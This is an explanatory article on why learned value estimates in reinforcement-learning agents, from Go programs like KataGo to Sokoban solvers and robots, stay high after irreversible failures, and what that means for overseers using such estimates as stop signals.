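# When an agent's value estimate stays high after it has failed

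## What is a value estimate, and what would it mean for it to register a failure?

A value estimate is an artificial agent's running forecast of how well it will do from its present position. Game-playing programs, robots and language-model agents all produce such forecasts in different forms, and the forecast can stay high after the agent has made a mistake that it cannot undo. In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them (*Solving Sokoban with forward-backward reinforcement learning*, 2021). Many moves are therefore irreversible, and a single mistake can make a level unsolvable (*Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). *PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows a level with two boxes in which a model commits to four moves (left, left, left, up) without looking at the board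 in between. It has miscounted the pushes, so the third move drives a box into a corner, and only a pull could get it out. The game continues, the fourth move walks the player into a wall, and play could continue until the moves run out.

An accurate forecast of success would have dropped to zero by the third move and stayed there. We can measure whether a real agent's forecast does this, but only after we define what it is a forecast of and exactly when a run counts as lost.

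### Value functions and how an agent learns one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and reward. The *state* is everything about the present moment that bears on what can happen next: in Sokoban, the positions of the player, the boxes and the walls. An *action* is one of the available moves, and the *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. After each action the environment returns a number, the *reward*. A *discount factor* γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further in the future. The *value function* then gives, for each state s, the total of discounted reward that the agent can expect if it goes on following its policy:

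V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over everything that could happen from s onwards, given chance and the policy. An agent almost never has the exact V, so it learns an approximation, the *value estimate*. The network that produces this estimate is usually called the *critic*.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) illustrates the idea with a corridor of three squares, A, B and C. Reaching the goal, just beyond C, gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. The agent always walks towards the goal. With γ = 0, only C has any value, because only the immediate reward counts. With γ = 1, all three squares are worth 1, which is correct but gives the agent no reason to hurry. With γ = 0.9, C is worth 1, B is worth 0.9 and A is worth 0.81.

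*Temporal-difference learning* arrives at these numbers from experience alone. After each step from a state s to a next state s′ with reward r, it moves the old estimate towards a fresher one:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The step size η (eta) sets how far each update moves the estimate. The update uses the estimate for the next state in place of the final result, which is not yet known. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* compares this to a drive home from work. A driver who expected a 30-minute trip, and who after 25 minutes in a traffic jam expects to need another 25, can correct the first guess towards 50 before arriving. The accuracy of that correction depends on the accuracy of the new guess.

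The table below shows the value estimates for the corridor with η = 1 and γ = 0.9. They all start at 0 and are correct after three runs. Suppose someone then walls off the goal, so that stepping out of C ends the run with no reward.

| After run | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (goal reached) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (goal reached) | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 (goal reached) | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 (goal walled off) | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |
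| 5 (goal walled off) | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 (goal walled off) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth run the agent walks towards a goal it can no longer reach, and its estimate rises from 0.81 to 0.9 to 1 on the way. That failure corrects the estimate for only the last square, C. Correcting the estimate for the first square takes three failures. With a smaller step size of 0.1, it takes seven failures just to bring C's estimate below one half.

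This correction happens during training. Developers commonly freeze the critic afterwards, so its output then changes within a run only when the state changes. If an agent playing Sokoban makes a bad push that leaves a box in a corner, the frozen critic's estimate can drop in response only if the critic learned during training that boards with a box in that corner end badly.

### Three different numbers called confidence

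Researchers use the word "confidence" for a critic's value, a predicted success probability, and a probability that a language model outputs as text when prompted. These numbers differ in scale and origin.

A critic's value is an amount of reward. As *RUDDER* (2018) explains, it also equals the probability of success if the only reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting. With discounting, the two differ. *Composing Dextrous Grasping and In-hand Manipulation* (2025) uses a robot hand's critic to pick a good starting position, and treats the critic's value as the success probability multiplied by γ^τ, where τ is the number of steps until success. With γ = 0.99, certain success 100 steps away has a value of about 0.37, while an even chance of success ten steps away has a value of about 0.45. An agent can therefore lose half its chance of success on the way to the goal while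 the correct value of its position goes up. Rewards for partial progress further weaken the link between value and the chance of success. If the agent gets one point for each Sokoban box on a target, a board with one box stuck and another still free can correctly have a positive value even though the level can no longer be solved.

A *predicted success probability* comes from a model trained to output one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, built such a model for robots that handle objects. It takes a description of the task and the most recent camera images. At the last step of an attempt, its training target is the outcome, 1 or 0 (softened for some failures). At every earlier step, the target is the next step's estimate from a slowly updated copy of the model. This is the corridor's rule again, with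 γ = 1 and a reward only at the end. The paper also proves that the ideal estimate at the next step equals the present one on average. An ideal estimate can still fall, but if the history so far gives reason to expect a drop at the next step, the estimate should have dropped already.

*From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) uses the same target for language-model agents, the probability that a task succeeds given the interaction so far, the next action and the policy followed afterwards. It shows that training signals computed from an imperfect critic still rank two actions correctly, on average, as long as their true success probabilities differ by more than a margin set by the critic's error. So a critic can be good enough to train an agent and still misestimate the probability of success.

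*Stated confidence* is the probability a language model outputs when prompted for one. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for it before, during and after a task. Unlike a critic's value, this number need not have played any part in training or affect anything the agent does. In *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), a separate read-only probe collects it and the agent's stopping rule doesn't use it, so an agent can state a probability of 10% and continue exactly as before.

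### When a run is lost

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define a *dead end* as a state from which even the best possible policy has zero probability of reaching the goal. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model behind the terms above. In Sokoban, a box in a corner that is not a target creates an unusually obvious dead end. Two boxes side by side against a wall also create one, unless both are already on targets. In general, one may have to solve a level to find out whether it is still solvable, and Sokoban is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every level.

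In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to intensive care, where a dead end is a state from which the patient will die whatever treatments follow. They assigned a reward of −1 to death and 0 to everything else, without discounting, and proved that a state is a dead end exactly when the best value still attainable from it is −1. They also built a toy grid in which a random number of steps can pass between entering a dead end and reaching the square that ends the game, during which the agent must choose actions "with the (false) hope of reaching" the exit.

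An agent's *point of no return* is the first step after which its real chance of success stays near zero. It depends on the agent's policy, as the value function does, whereas a dead end depends only on the environment. An agent can therefore pass its point of no return without being in a dead end. In the corridor with its goal open, for example, an agent that steps forward from A but back from B shuttles between the two squares forever, so its value at A is zero. An agent that keeps walking forward has a value of 0.81 on the same square.

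The Sokoban game at the start has this structure too. The board became a dead end at the third move, but the model had no chance once it had fixed all four moves, which it did before making the first. A player who looked at the board after two moves could still have solved the level. That interval is valuable to an overseer because a person or a stronger model who takes over before the dead end can still rescue the run, while stopping the agent afterwards only limits the damage.

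*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures the point of no return by restarting an agent many times from a given step of a failed run, with the remaining step budget, and counting how often it succeeds. The point of no return is the first step from which the upper confidence bound on that success rate stays at or below 0.15 for the rest of the run. Showing that the success rate is near zero therefore takes enough restarts. By the paper's formula, eight failures in eight restarts leave the upper bound at about 0.25, which is too high, while sixteen failures in sixteen restarts bring it to about 0.145. The definition also depends on the step budget, so an agent with two steps left may be past its point of no return on a board that it would solve with twenty.

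*Detection lag* is the time from the point of no return until the agent's estimate falls. The timeline below shows one failed run with invented numbers. Here, the estimate has fallen once it drops below 0.5.

```
step              0         12            20                34          40
                  |---------|-------------|-----------------|-----------|
                  start     point of      board is          estimate    run
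                            no return     a dead end        falls       ends

real chance       0.70      0.03          0.00              0.00        0.00
agent's estimate  0.72      0.74          0.78              0.31        0.12

                            |--- detection lag: 22 steps ---|
```

The cut-off of 0.5 is a choice, and studies that choose differently can report different lags for the same runs. If the estimate had fallen at step 7 instead, it would have given a warning with a *lead time* of five steps.

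A good estimate can still lag behind a failure. Suppose a robot snaps a part that its camera cannot see. Its chance of success drops to zero at once, but its observations don't show this, so even the best forecast based on them would stay high until some evidence arrived.

### Calibration and discrimination

Detection lag describes a single run. Over many runs, researchers grade an estimate by its calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, an agent that expresses 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*). *Discrimination* is how well the estimate separates runs that fail from runs that succeed. The usual measure is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly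 chosen successful run has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

Now take 1,000 runs, of which 50 fail, and an estimator that always says 95%. Since 95% of the runs do succeed, its calibration is perfect. For the AUROC there are 950 × 50 = 47,500 pairs of a success and a failure, and every one of them is a tie. With half credit for ties, the convention in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, the AUROC is exactly 0.5. (The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print counts only pairs in which the success scores strictly higher, and under it this estimator would get 0. The difference matters wherever many runs share the same score.)

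The estimator identifies no failures because its estimate stays at 95% in every run. Suppose an overseer sets a *stop threshold*, a level of confidence below which the agent must halt. A threshold of 95% or lower lets all 50 failing runs continue to the end, while a higher one stops all 950 good runs as well as the failing ones. In each failed run, the detection lag never ends.

Another estimator might output 60% for every run that will succeed and 55% for every run that will fail. It is badly calibrated, since the runs it rates at 60% always succeed. But its AUROC is 1.0, and a stop threshold of 57% halts all 50 failures and no successes. An overseer with records of past runs could repair the calibration by reading 60% as "succeeds" and 55% as "fails". This kind of relabelling can't help the estimator that always outputs 95%.

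A single overall grade can hide an estimator's failure to register failures. Rabanser and colleagues base their summary grade for predictability on the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The constant 95% estimate scores 0.0475, while the estimator that catches every failure scores 0.167. Failures are so rare here that missing all of them raises the constant estimate's score very little.

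An agent's estimates can have a high AUROC even if the agent doesn't notice when a run has gone wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) distinguishes a pooled AUROC, which compares successes and failures across all tasks, from a within-task AUROC, which compares only attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent tries an easy task 100 times and succeeds 90 times, then tries a hard task 100 times and succeeds 10 times. On every attempt, it gives the average success rate for that task, 90% or 10%, as its estimate. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, but the within-task AUROC is 0.5 because every attempt at a given task has the same score. The estimates distinguish the easy task from the hard one but can't help tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. The paper also restricts the comparison to attempts at the same step number, since confidence can be higher merely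 because a run is nearly over.

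## How have game-playing programs kept predicting victory in lost positions?

Board games are good for comparing a value estimate with the truth, because the program produces an estimate every turn and the rules determine who won. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. A Go program is rewarded only for winning, with no discounting, so its value estimate is also its predicted chance of winning.

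### AlphaGo's fourth game

In March 2016 Google's program AlphaGo won the first three games of a best-of-five match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Lee won the fourth after a surprising move 78. Demis Hassabis, who led the AlphaGo team, tweeted that the program had made a mistake at move 79 but thought it was doing well until move 87. According to NPR (2016), he then clarified that by "thought" he meant only the output of AlphaGo's value network, which was around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87. AlphaGo never recovered, and it resigned.

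AlphaGo played three more moves (81, 83 and 85) between the mistake and the drop in its value estimate. The eight-move gap is counted from the mistake, but the position may have become unwinnable somewhat later, so the detection lag could be shorter. AlphaGo's estimate of a 70% chance of winning also left a fair chance of losing. Later programs have been far more confident in worse positions.

### KataGo and the ring-shaped groups

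KataGo is a free Go program that David Wu published in 2019. Its neural network has a policy head, which proposes moves, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning. The value head learns by predicting who will win games that KataGo plays against itself, known as *self-play*. Before each move, KataGo runs a tree search, which tries promising continuations, evaluates the resulting positions with the network and combines the results. Search is measured in *visits*, and at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is much stronger than any human.

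Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, even though human amateurs can beat it. In these games, KataGo builds a large ring of connected stones. The opponent surrounds the ring, KataGo fails to defend it in time, and the capture decides the game.

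KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of such a game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues also scored the predictions with cross-entropy, a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. A 50% forecast receives a penalty of 0.69 whoever wins, while a 99% forecast of victory receives a penalty of 4.6 if the game is lost. In the games KataGo lost, its average penalty stayed higher than in self-play until about 40 to 50 moves from the end.

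*Game analysis*, the same team's page of annotated games, shows how long the error can last. In one game KataGo's estimate passed 90% by move 9, when a strong human would also have had a large advantage. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. After that nothing could save it, but the game lasted another 109 moves. If the estimate fell at about the average time, 40 to 50 moves before the end, the detection lag was around 60 moves, half of them KataGo's own.

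The board was winnable until move 189, so a competent player who took over at move 150 would have won. But KataGo wins fewer than 3% of its games against the finished version of this opponent, so its own chance of success was near zero from the first move, and so was the correct value of its policy against that opponent. The value head had instead learned to estimate the chance of winning against a copy of KataGo. That difference can justify a high estimate early in the game, when KataGo had the better position, but not after move 189, when any competent opponent would have won.

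More search helps, but slowly. The attacker's win rate fell to 82% against KataGo at one million visits per move and to 72% at ten million, each measured over 50 games. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The team also analysed positions from five lost games with a billion visits, and KataGo still failed to find the correct move. Search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so it can correct a misjudged ring only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly.

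### When the estimate flickers

In some games the estimate swings back and forth before it settles. *Game analysis* gives these readings for a game in which KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move:

| Move | KataGo's predicted chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |
| 273 | (the opponent captures the ring) |

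After the capture, KataGo's estimate stayed below 1% until the end of the game. The swings came during a *ko* fight, in which players can capture single stones back and forth but must play elsewhere before recapturing. One move can decide such a fight, so some movement in the estimate is reasonable. But the opponent's estimate changed much more slowly and was less confident. Its value head was trained on games against KataGo, so it was predicting the result of this particular matchup.

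A stop threshold is hard to use when the estimate flickers. An overseer who halted the program the first time its estimate fell below 50% would have stopped this game by move 250, at least 23 moves before the capture. The same rule would also stop any game that was going well but had a brief dip. If the overseer instead waited for the estimate to stay low, the recoveries at moves 254 and 268 would restart the wait, and the last fall came one move before the capture. Someone who checked only at move 254 or move 268 would have seen an estimate of almost certain victory. The detection lag is also ambiguous, since measuring to the last fall instead of the first adds 22 moves.

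The swings are evidence that the estimate is unreliable. When a perfectly calibrated estimate stands at 1%, the program goes on to win 1% of games. It must also win 99% of the games in which the estimate later reaches 99%, so these can be at most 0.01/0.99, or one in 99, of all the games. The same limit applies to a fall from 99% to 1%. KataGo's estimate made four such reversals between moves 250 and 272. From its position at move 250, a calibrated estimate would do this at most once in 99⁴ games, or about once in 96 million. An overseer can conclude from this pattern that the estimate no longer reliably reflects the position, but not which of its two extremes is right. How useful such swings would be as a warning sign depends on how often they occur in games KataGo goes on to win.

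### Why rings, and what training on them achieved

Wu attributes the error mainly to a shortage of examples. Replying to a post titled *Beyond the Board*, he explained that ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, and that what the network learns from ordinary fights between large groups doesn't carry over to them well enough. Ring fights also vary greatly with the size of the ring, the room to live inside it and the state of the groups around it. KataGo can therefore misjudge even some cases that humans consider simple.

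In an All Things Go podcast interview, adapted in Go Magic's article *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives an example of a rule that fails for groups of stones that form a ring. A group is safe from capture if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. An eye is usually false, meaning it won't protect the group, if the opponent controls at least two of the four corner points around it. In a ring, two eyes that look false by this rule can both be real. Humans also get this wrong at first but usually learn it quickly once someone explains it.

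Wang and colleagues found a sign of the problem in the network's internal activity. They compared the activity on two boards that differed by one stone, so that a ring was complete on one and broken on the other. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26. Training on ring positions changed those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

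If the cause is that such positions are rare in training, adding examples should help. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker's win rate fell steadily. It won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new networks, it won 47% of 400 games with KataGo using 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

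Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two defences of their own. The first defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information mostly from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, whose layers can relate distant points directly. The table shows how often each program lost to an attacker trained or retrained against it.

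| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no ring training | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 figure for 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary of the work. The rows don't form a clear trend because the attackers differ in how long they trained and how well they perform against deep search. All the attackers won by capturing rings.

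After nine rounds of defensive training, the final program beat all the attackers from earlier rounds in most games, given at least modest search. A new attacker, trained without access to the earlier rounds and with less than 5% of the defender's computing budget, still won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Humans find the differences between these rings subtle and the rings about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues conclude that KataGo's training generalises poorly from one kind of ring to another.

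Another KataGo failure involves no ring. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops it from taking a stone back. An attacker using this won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Wu looked at the raw network outputs and, in his reply to *Beyond the Board*, described a blind spot two or three moves deep that the policy and value heads share. The predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the repetition rule. Because the blind spot is shallow, search corrects it more easily than a misjudged ring.

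### Changing the network

The transformer experiment tested whether convolution caused the failure. Wu had suggested that a convolutional network learns a local method for deciding whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on larger groups. According to the project's page *Vision transformer*, the transformer program played at about the level of the strongest professionals when it used 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. Even with twice as many visits, it lost 78% of its games to the retrained attacker. In one of those losses, its position was hopeless from move 283, and the attacker captured the ring 52 moves later. Convolution therefore can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely remaining candidate, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

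A network that mixed convolutional and transformer blocks did better in a narrower test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 conference paper by Ju, Wu and colleagues, compared a ten-block convolutional network with one in which three of the ten blocks were transformers. Both learned from a million human games instead of self-play. The researchers took 24 positions that already contained a ring and played each one 30 times against the original attacker. The attack succeeded against the convolutional network in 70.44% of the games and against the mixed one in 23.91%.

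They also had each network predict who would own the points of the ring at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 (White) to 1 (Black). The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed network. Predicting 0 everywhere would give an error of 1, so the convolutional network was often confidently wrong, and the mixed network was on average about as accurate as if it had always predicted 0. The attacker had never trained against either network. KataGo's ring training had also stopped the original attacker, until someone retrained that attacker.

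### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's developers have kept correcting it. The project's *Extra Networks* page mentions that training to fix blind spots and misjudged positions continued through 2025. It also warns that very small networks have too few layers to take in the whole board, which makes them especially weak in fights between very large groups. In the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying research problem unsolved, because there will always be some combination of ring size and surrounding fights that KataGo hasn't trained on.

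In summer 2026 KataGo released networks built on transformers. AI Sensei, a service that analyses players' games, reports in *Transformers are here* that they give stronger analysis and "fewer misreads in complicated fights". This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the new networks can withstand an attacker retrained against them, and such attackers have beaten every earlier defence.

KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, became the first professional to beat it in an official game, with a two-stone head start (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). He went on to win the series 2–1 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). By contrast, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on Wang's team, had used the ring strategy to beat an earlier KataGo after giving the program a nine-stone head start.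 A program's general strength is therefore weak evidence that its estimate is right in a particular unusual position.

### Dead ends in Sokoban

In Go, a bad estimate may reflect an unfamiliar opponent. The box-pushing puzzle Sokoban has no opponent, and a solver can often establish whether a board is still winnable. *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks* (Feng, Gomes and Selman, 2022) uses this to test whether a network can recognise a dead end one move ahead.

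The network has two heads. The policy head gives a probability to each of the four directions the player can move. The value head outputs the logarithm of the estimated number of moves left to the solution, so a lower value is better. The network learned from a conventional solver's solutions. For every board along a solution, the training data gave the solver's next move and the number of moves remaining.

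For the test, Feng and colleagues sampled 2,000 boards from each of three sets of levels and used the solver to find which next moves led to dead ends. On each board, the policy head passed if it gave the solver's move a higher probability than every dead-end move, and the value head passed if it estimated fewer remaining moves after the solver's move than after any dead-end move.

| Levels | Policy head passes | Value head passes |
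|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 93% | 41% |
| Unseen test levels | 81% | 38% |
| Hard levels the solver could not solve in two hours | 68% | 37% |

With four directions, a board has at most three dead-end moves. Random guessing would pass half the time on a board with one dead-end move, a third of the time with two and a quarter of the time with three. The value head passed 37–41% of the time, which is within that range, so it may have done little better than guessing, even on levels from its training set.

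One likely reason is that every board in the training data came from a successful solution, so the value head was never trained on boards labelled as dead ends. It also had to make a very fine distinction. With 200 moves left, the correct next board has 199, a difference of half a percent, and a dead-end board can look almost identical. The policy head had an easier task because it had been trained to choose the solver's move over the alternatives, which is almost exactly what the test measures.

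The test compares moves from the same board. It doesn't track whether the value head's estimate gets worse over the many moves after a dead end, so it can't measure how long the value head takes to detect one. It also doesn't show that the value head is useless. Feng and colleagues ran searches of up to 32,000 boards on the test levels. Searches guided by the value head alone solved 19.6% of the levels, those guided by the policy head alone solved 44.6%, and those guided by both heads and the number of moves already made solved 50.0%. Most wrong turns in the searches they plotted added fewer than five boards, but at a few critical points the search explored a large region with no solution nearby.

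An overseer might therefore learn more from the policy head than from the value head, but only before the mistake. A low probability on the agent's next move could be a sign that the move leads to a dead end. Once the box is stuck, the policy head's probabilities for the four directions still add up to 100%, even if none of them leads to a solution. The policy head can also make the same error as the value head, as it did in KataGo's gift positions, and then an overseer couldn't detect the mistake from either output.

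## Why can a learned value function miss a failure that cannot be undone?

A critic may give a lost position a high value because its training data has gaps, like the missing dead ends in the Sokoban experiment. The update rule can also be slow to correct the estimate, the network can fail to distinguish clearly between winnable and lost positions, and the agent's sensors may not detect the failure.

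### Training data that stop at the failure

In many training set-ups, a failure ends the episode. When a simulated robot falls over, the simulator puts it back on its feet for a new attempt. The value function learns from the steps that led to the fall but gets no data about lying on the floor. After deployment, nothing resets the robot, and the value function's estimate for a robot on the floor depends on how the network extrapolates from upright ones.

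Dead ends can also appear in the data too rarely, as ring-shaped groups did in KataGo's self-play. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023) trained agents on small planning puzzles and tested them on larger ones. In one puzzle, Spanner, a worker walks down a corridor, collecting spanners to tighten nuts at the far end. The worker can't turn back and each spanner works only once, so walking past too many spanners leads to a dead end. The critic estimates the discounted number of steps to the goal. With the study's discount factor γ of 0.999, the estimate for a dead end should be 1/(1 − γ) = 1,000.

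Two versions of the learning algorithm solved 18 and 15 of the 22 test puzzles. They failed on puzzles with more spanners or nuts than any they had trained on. This type of network can represent the difference between a dead end and a solvable state, so it didn't cause the failures. When the researchers replaced the learned critic with an exact calculation of every state's value, the resulting agent solved all 22. That calculation needs a complete list of states, so it works only for small training puzzles.

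Ståhlberg and colleagues infer that the original algorithms sampled dead ends too rarely. The critic may also have learned too slowly from the dead ends that the agent did sample, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations. The exact calculation covered every dead end and also gave each one its full cost of 1,000 immediately, whereas a learned critic's estimate rises towards 1,000 in small steps.

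A method can also distort the data it has. In contrastive reinforcement learning, the critic learns which later positions tend to follow from a given state and action, using examples from the rest of the same attempt. If a robot falls after ten more steps, all the examples come from those ten steps, and the method treats them as the robot's whole future. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) proved that the resulting values are on average either exactly right or too high. Within one attempt, the values are inflated by a factor of 1/(1 − γᴸ), where γ is the discount factor and L is the number of steps left before the failure, so the error is largest just before the failure. With γ = 0.99, the factor is about 1.6 when the fall is 100 steps away, 10.5 when it is ten steps away and 100 when it is one step away.

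Their correction adds a small second network that estimates how much of the discounted future will come before a failure. The only information it needs is whether a failure ended the run. The corrected robots spent more time at their goals on average in all twelve simulated navigation and walking tasks. In one task where a humanoid must avoid pits, the average rose from 8 to 474 of 1,000 steps. However, the method counts a run that reaches the time limit as a survival, so a robot wedged in a corner until time runs out would get a high survival estimate.

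### What a run is worth after its last step

Developers also have to choose a value for whatever follows the end of an episode. Software libraries generally use zero, but *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State* (Kobayashi, 2023) points out that zero is often not neutral. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and γ = 0.99. An agent that carries on forever then has a value of −100, while one that fails at the next step has a value of −1, so failing at once is the better option. If every step instead gives a reward of 1, the zero makes failure unattractive, but it also makes reaching the goal unattractive when that ends the episode.

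Kobayashi tested this on a real robot, a chain of five motor units hanging from a bar. It had to swing as far as possible with its joints moving together. The reward was always negative, and a run ended in failure if any motor drew more than 1 ampere. Three ways of handling that ending gave different results, each over three training runs:

- With a value of zero after the failure, the robot learned to reach the overcurrent as fast as possible.
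- When the critic valued the next state as though the run had continued, the robot kept repeating the failure, because nothing in the reward reflected the current.
- When the algorithm deliberately subtracted an amount from the value at each failure, the robot learned to swing and kept the current down.

In one simulated double-pendulum task, shifting all the rewards below zero cut the average score from 8,662 to 36 under the zero rule, but only from 9,358 to 8,132 under Kobayashi's correction.

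Under the zero rule, a critic that gives a high value just before a failure may be predicting the reward correctly. In that case, a more accurate critic wouldn't help, because the reward and the ending rule together make the states before the failure valuable. Stopping the agent whenever the critic's value fell below a threshold would halt it during long, normal operation and let it continue as it approached the failure.

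Counting every timed-out run as a failure causes the opposite error, because the critic then underrates attempts that only needed more time. Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, reduced this error for robot arms by giving a state from a timed-out run a better value if it resembled a state from a successful run. In all three of their tasks, the new critic was better than the critics it was compared with at identifying when success was within reach, but it was consistently the worst at identifying runs that would not succeed, since hopeless states can also resemble promising ones.

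### Slow correction

Even an agent that visits a dead end many times may be slow to learn that it is one. Consider a dead state in which every action leads back to the same state with zero reward, and call the critic's current estimate for it V. The next state's estimate is then also V, and the temporal-difference update becomes

V ← V + η[0 + γV − V] = V(1 − η(1 − γ))

With a step size η of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each visit multiplies the estimate by 0.999, so it takes about 693 visits to halve. If the critic instead learned from the actual return, which is zero, the update would be V ← V(1 − η), and the estimate would halve in about seven visits, as C's did in the corridor with the walled-off goal.

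The term in square brackets is the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the old estimate and one improved by a single step of experience (*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form). In the dead state it equals −(1 − γ)V, or −0.01V in this example. The critic is comparing its estimate with a target computed from that same estimate, and only the discount separates the two. The closer γ is to 1, the smaller the error and the slower the correction:

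| Discount factor γ | Error at each visit | Visits needed to halve the estimate (η = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1V | 69 |
| 0.99 | −0.01V | 693 |
| 0.999 | −0.001V | 6,931 |
| 1 | 0 | never |

This can also happen while the agent is moving. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) defines an irreversible outcome as a set of states that the agent can't leave and that doesn't contain the goal. If every state in such a set has the same estimate V and gives no reward, each step again produces an error of only −(1 − γ)V. In a large set, the agent could visit a different state at every step without ever producing a large error.

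A network shares its parameters between states, so a visit to one dead state can help correct the value estimates of others. The figures in the table therefore don't carry over exactly, but the general tendency does. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), learning from full returns corrects every pattern of error at the same rate, while temporal-difference learning is slower to correct smooth patterns, in which successive states have similar errors. The pattern is as smooth as possible when all the states in a trap are overrated by the same amount.

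The value estimate falls faster if the run ends in the dead state and the critic's target for that last step is zero. The error is then −V, and one update lowers the estimate by a tenth, as much as about 105 visits without an ending. But many stuck agents never trigger a failure signal and run out of time instead. Kobayashi notes that newer training software distinguishes time limits from other endings. If the algorithm responds to a time limit by using the critic's own estimate of what would have followed, a stuck run ends without the large correction.

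A wrong value function is also hard to notice when its measured error is small. Developers often judge a critic by its *Bellman error*, the difference between its estimate for a state and the estimate implied by the reward and the next state. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) showed that this is a poor guide to accuracy, because errors in the two estimates can cancel. With limited data, infinitely many wrong value functions can have a Bellman error of zero.

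*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example about when to replace an engine. The data cover three state-action pairs and leave out a fourth. If the estimate for the missing pair is ten units too high, the estimates for the other three can fit the data perfectly and still be wrong by 7.36 to 9.00 units. An overseer who watched the Bellman error on these data would see zero throughout. Missing data and slow correction can thus reinforce each other, because a wrong value outside the data supports wrong values inside it without producing an error that would correct them.

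### Blurred boundaries and leaking errors

One push in Sokoban can reduce the true chance of success from nearly 1 to 0 while barely changing the board. Neural networks have trouble fitting such sudden changes because training tends to produce smooth functions, a tendency that *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (2022) examines in value networks. A network may therefore assign too high a value to a lost position that looks similar to a winnable one.

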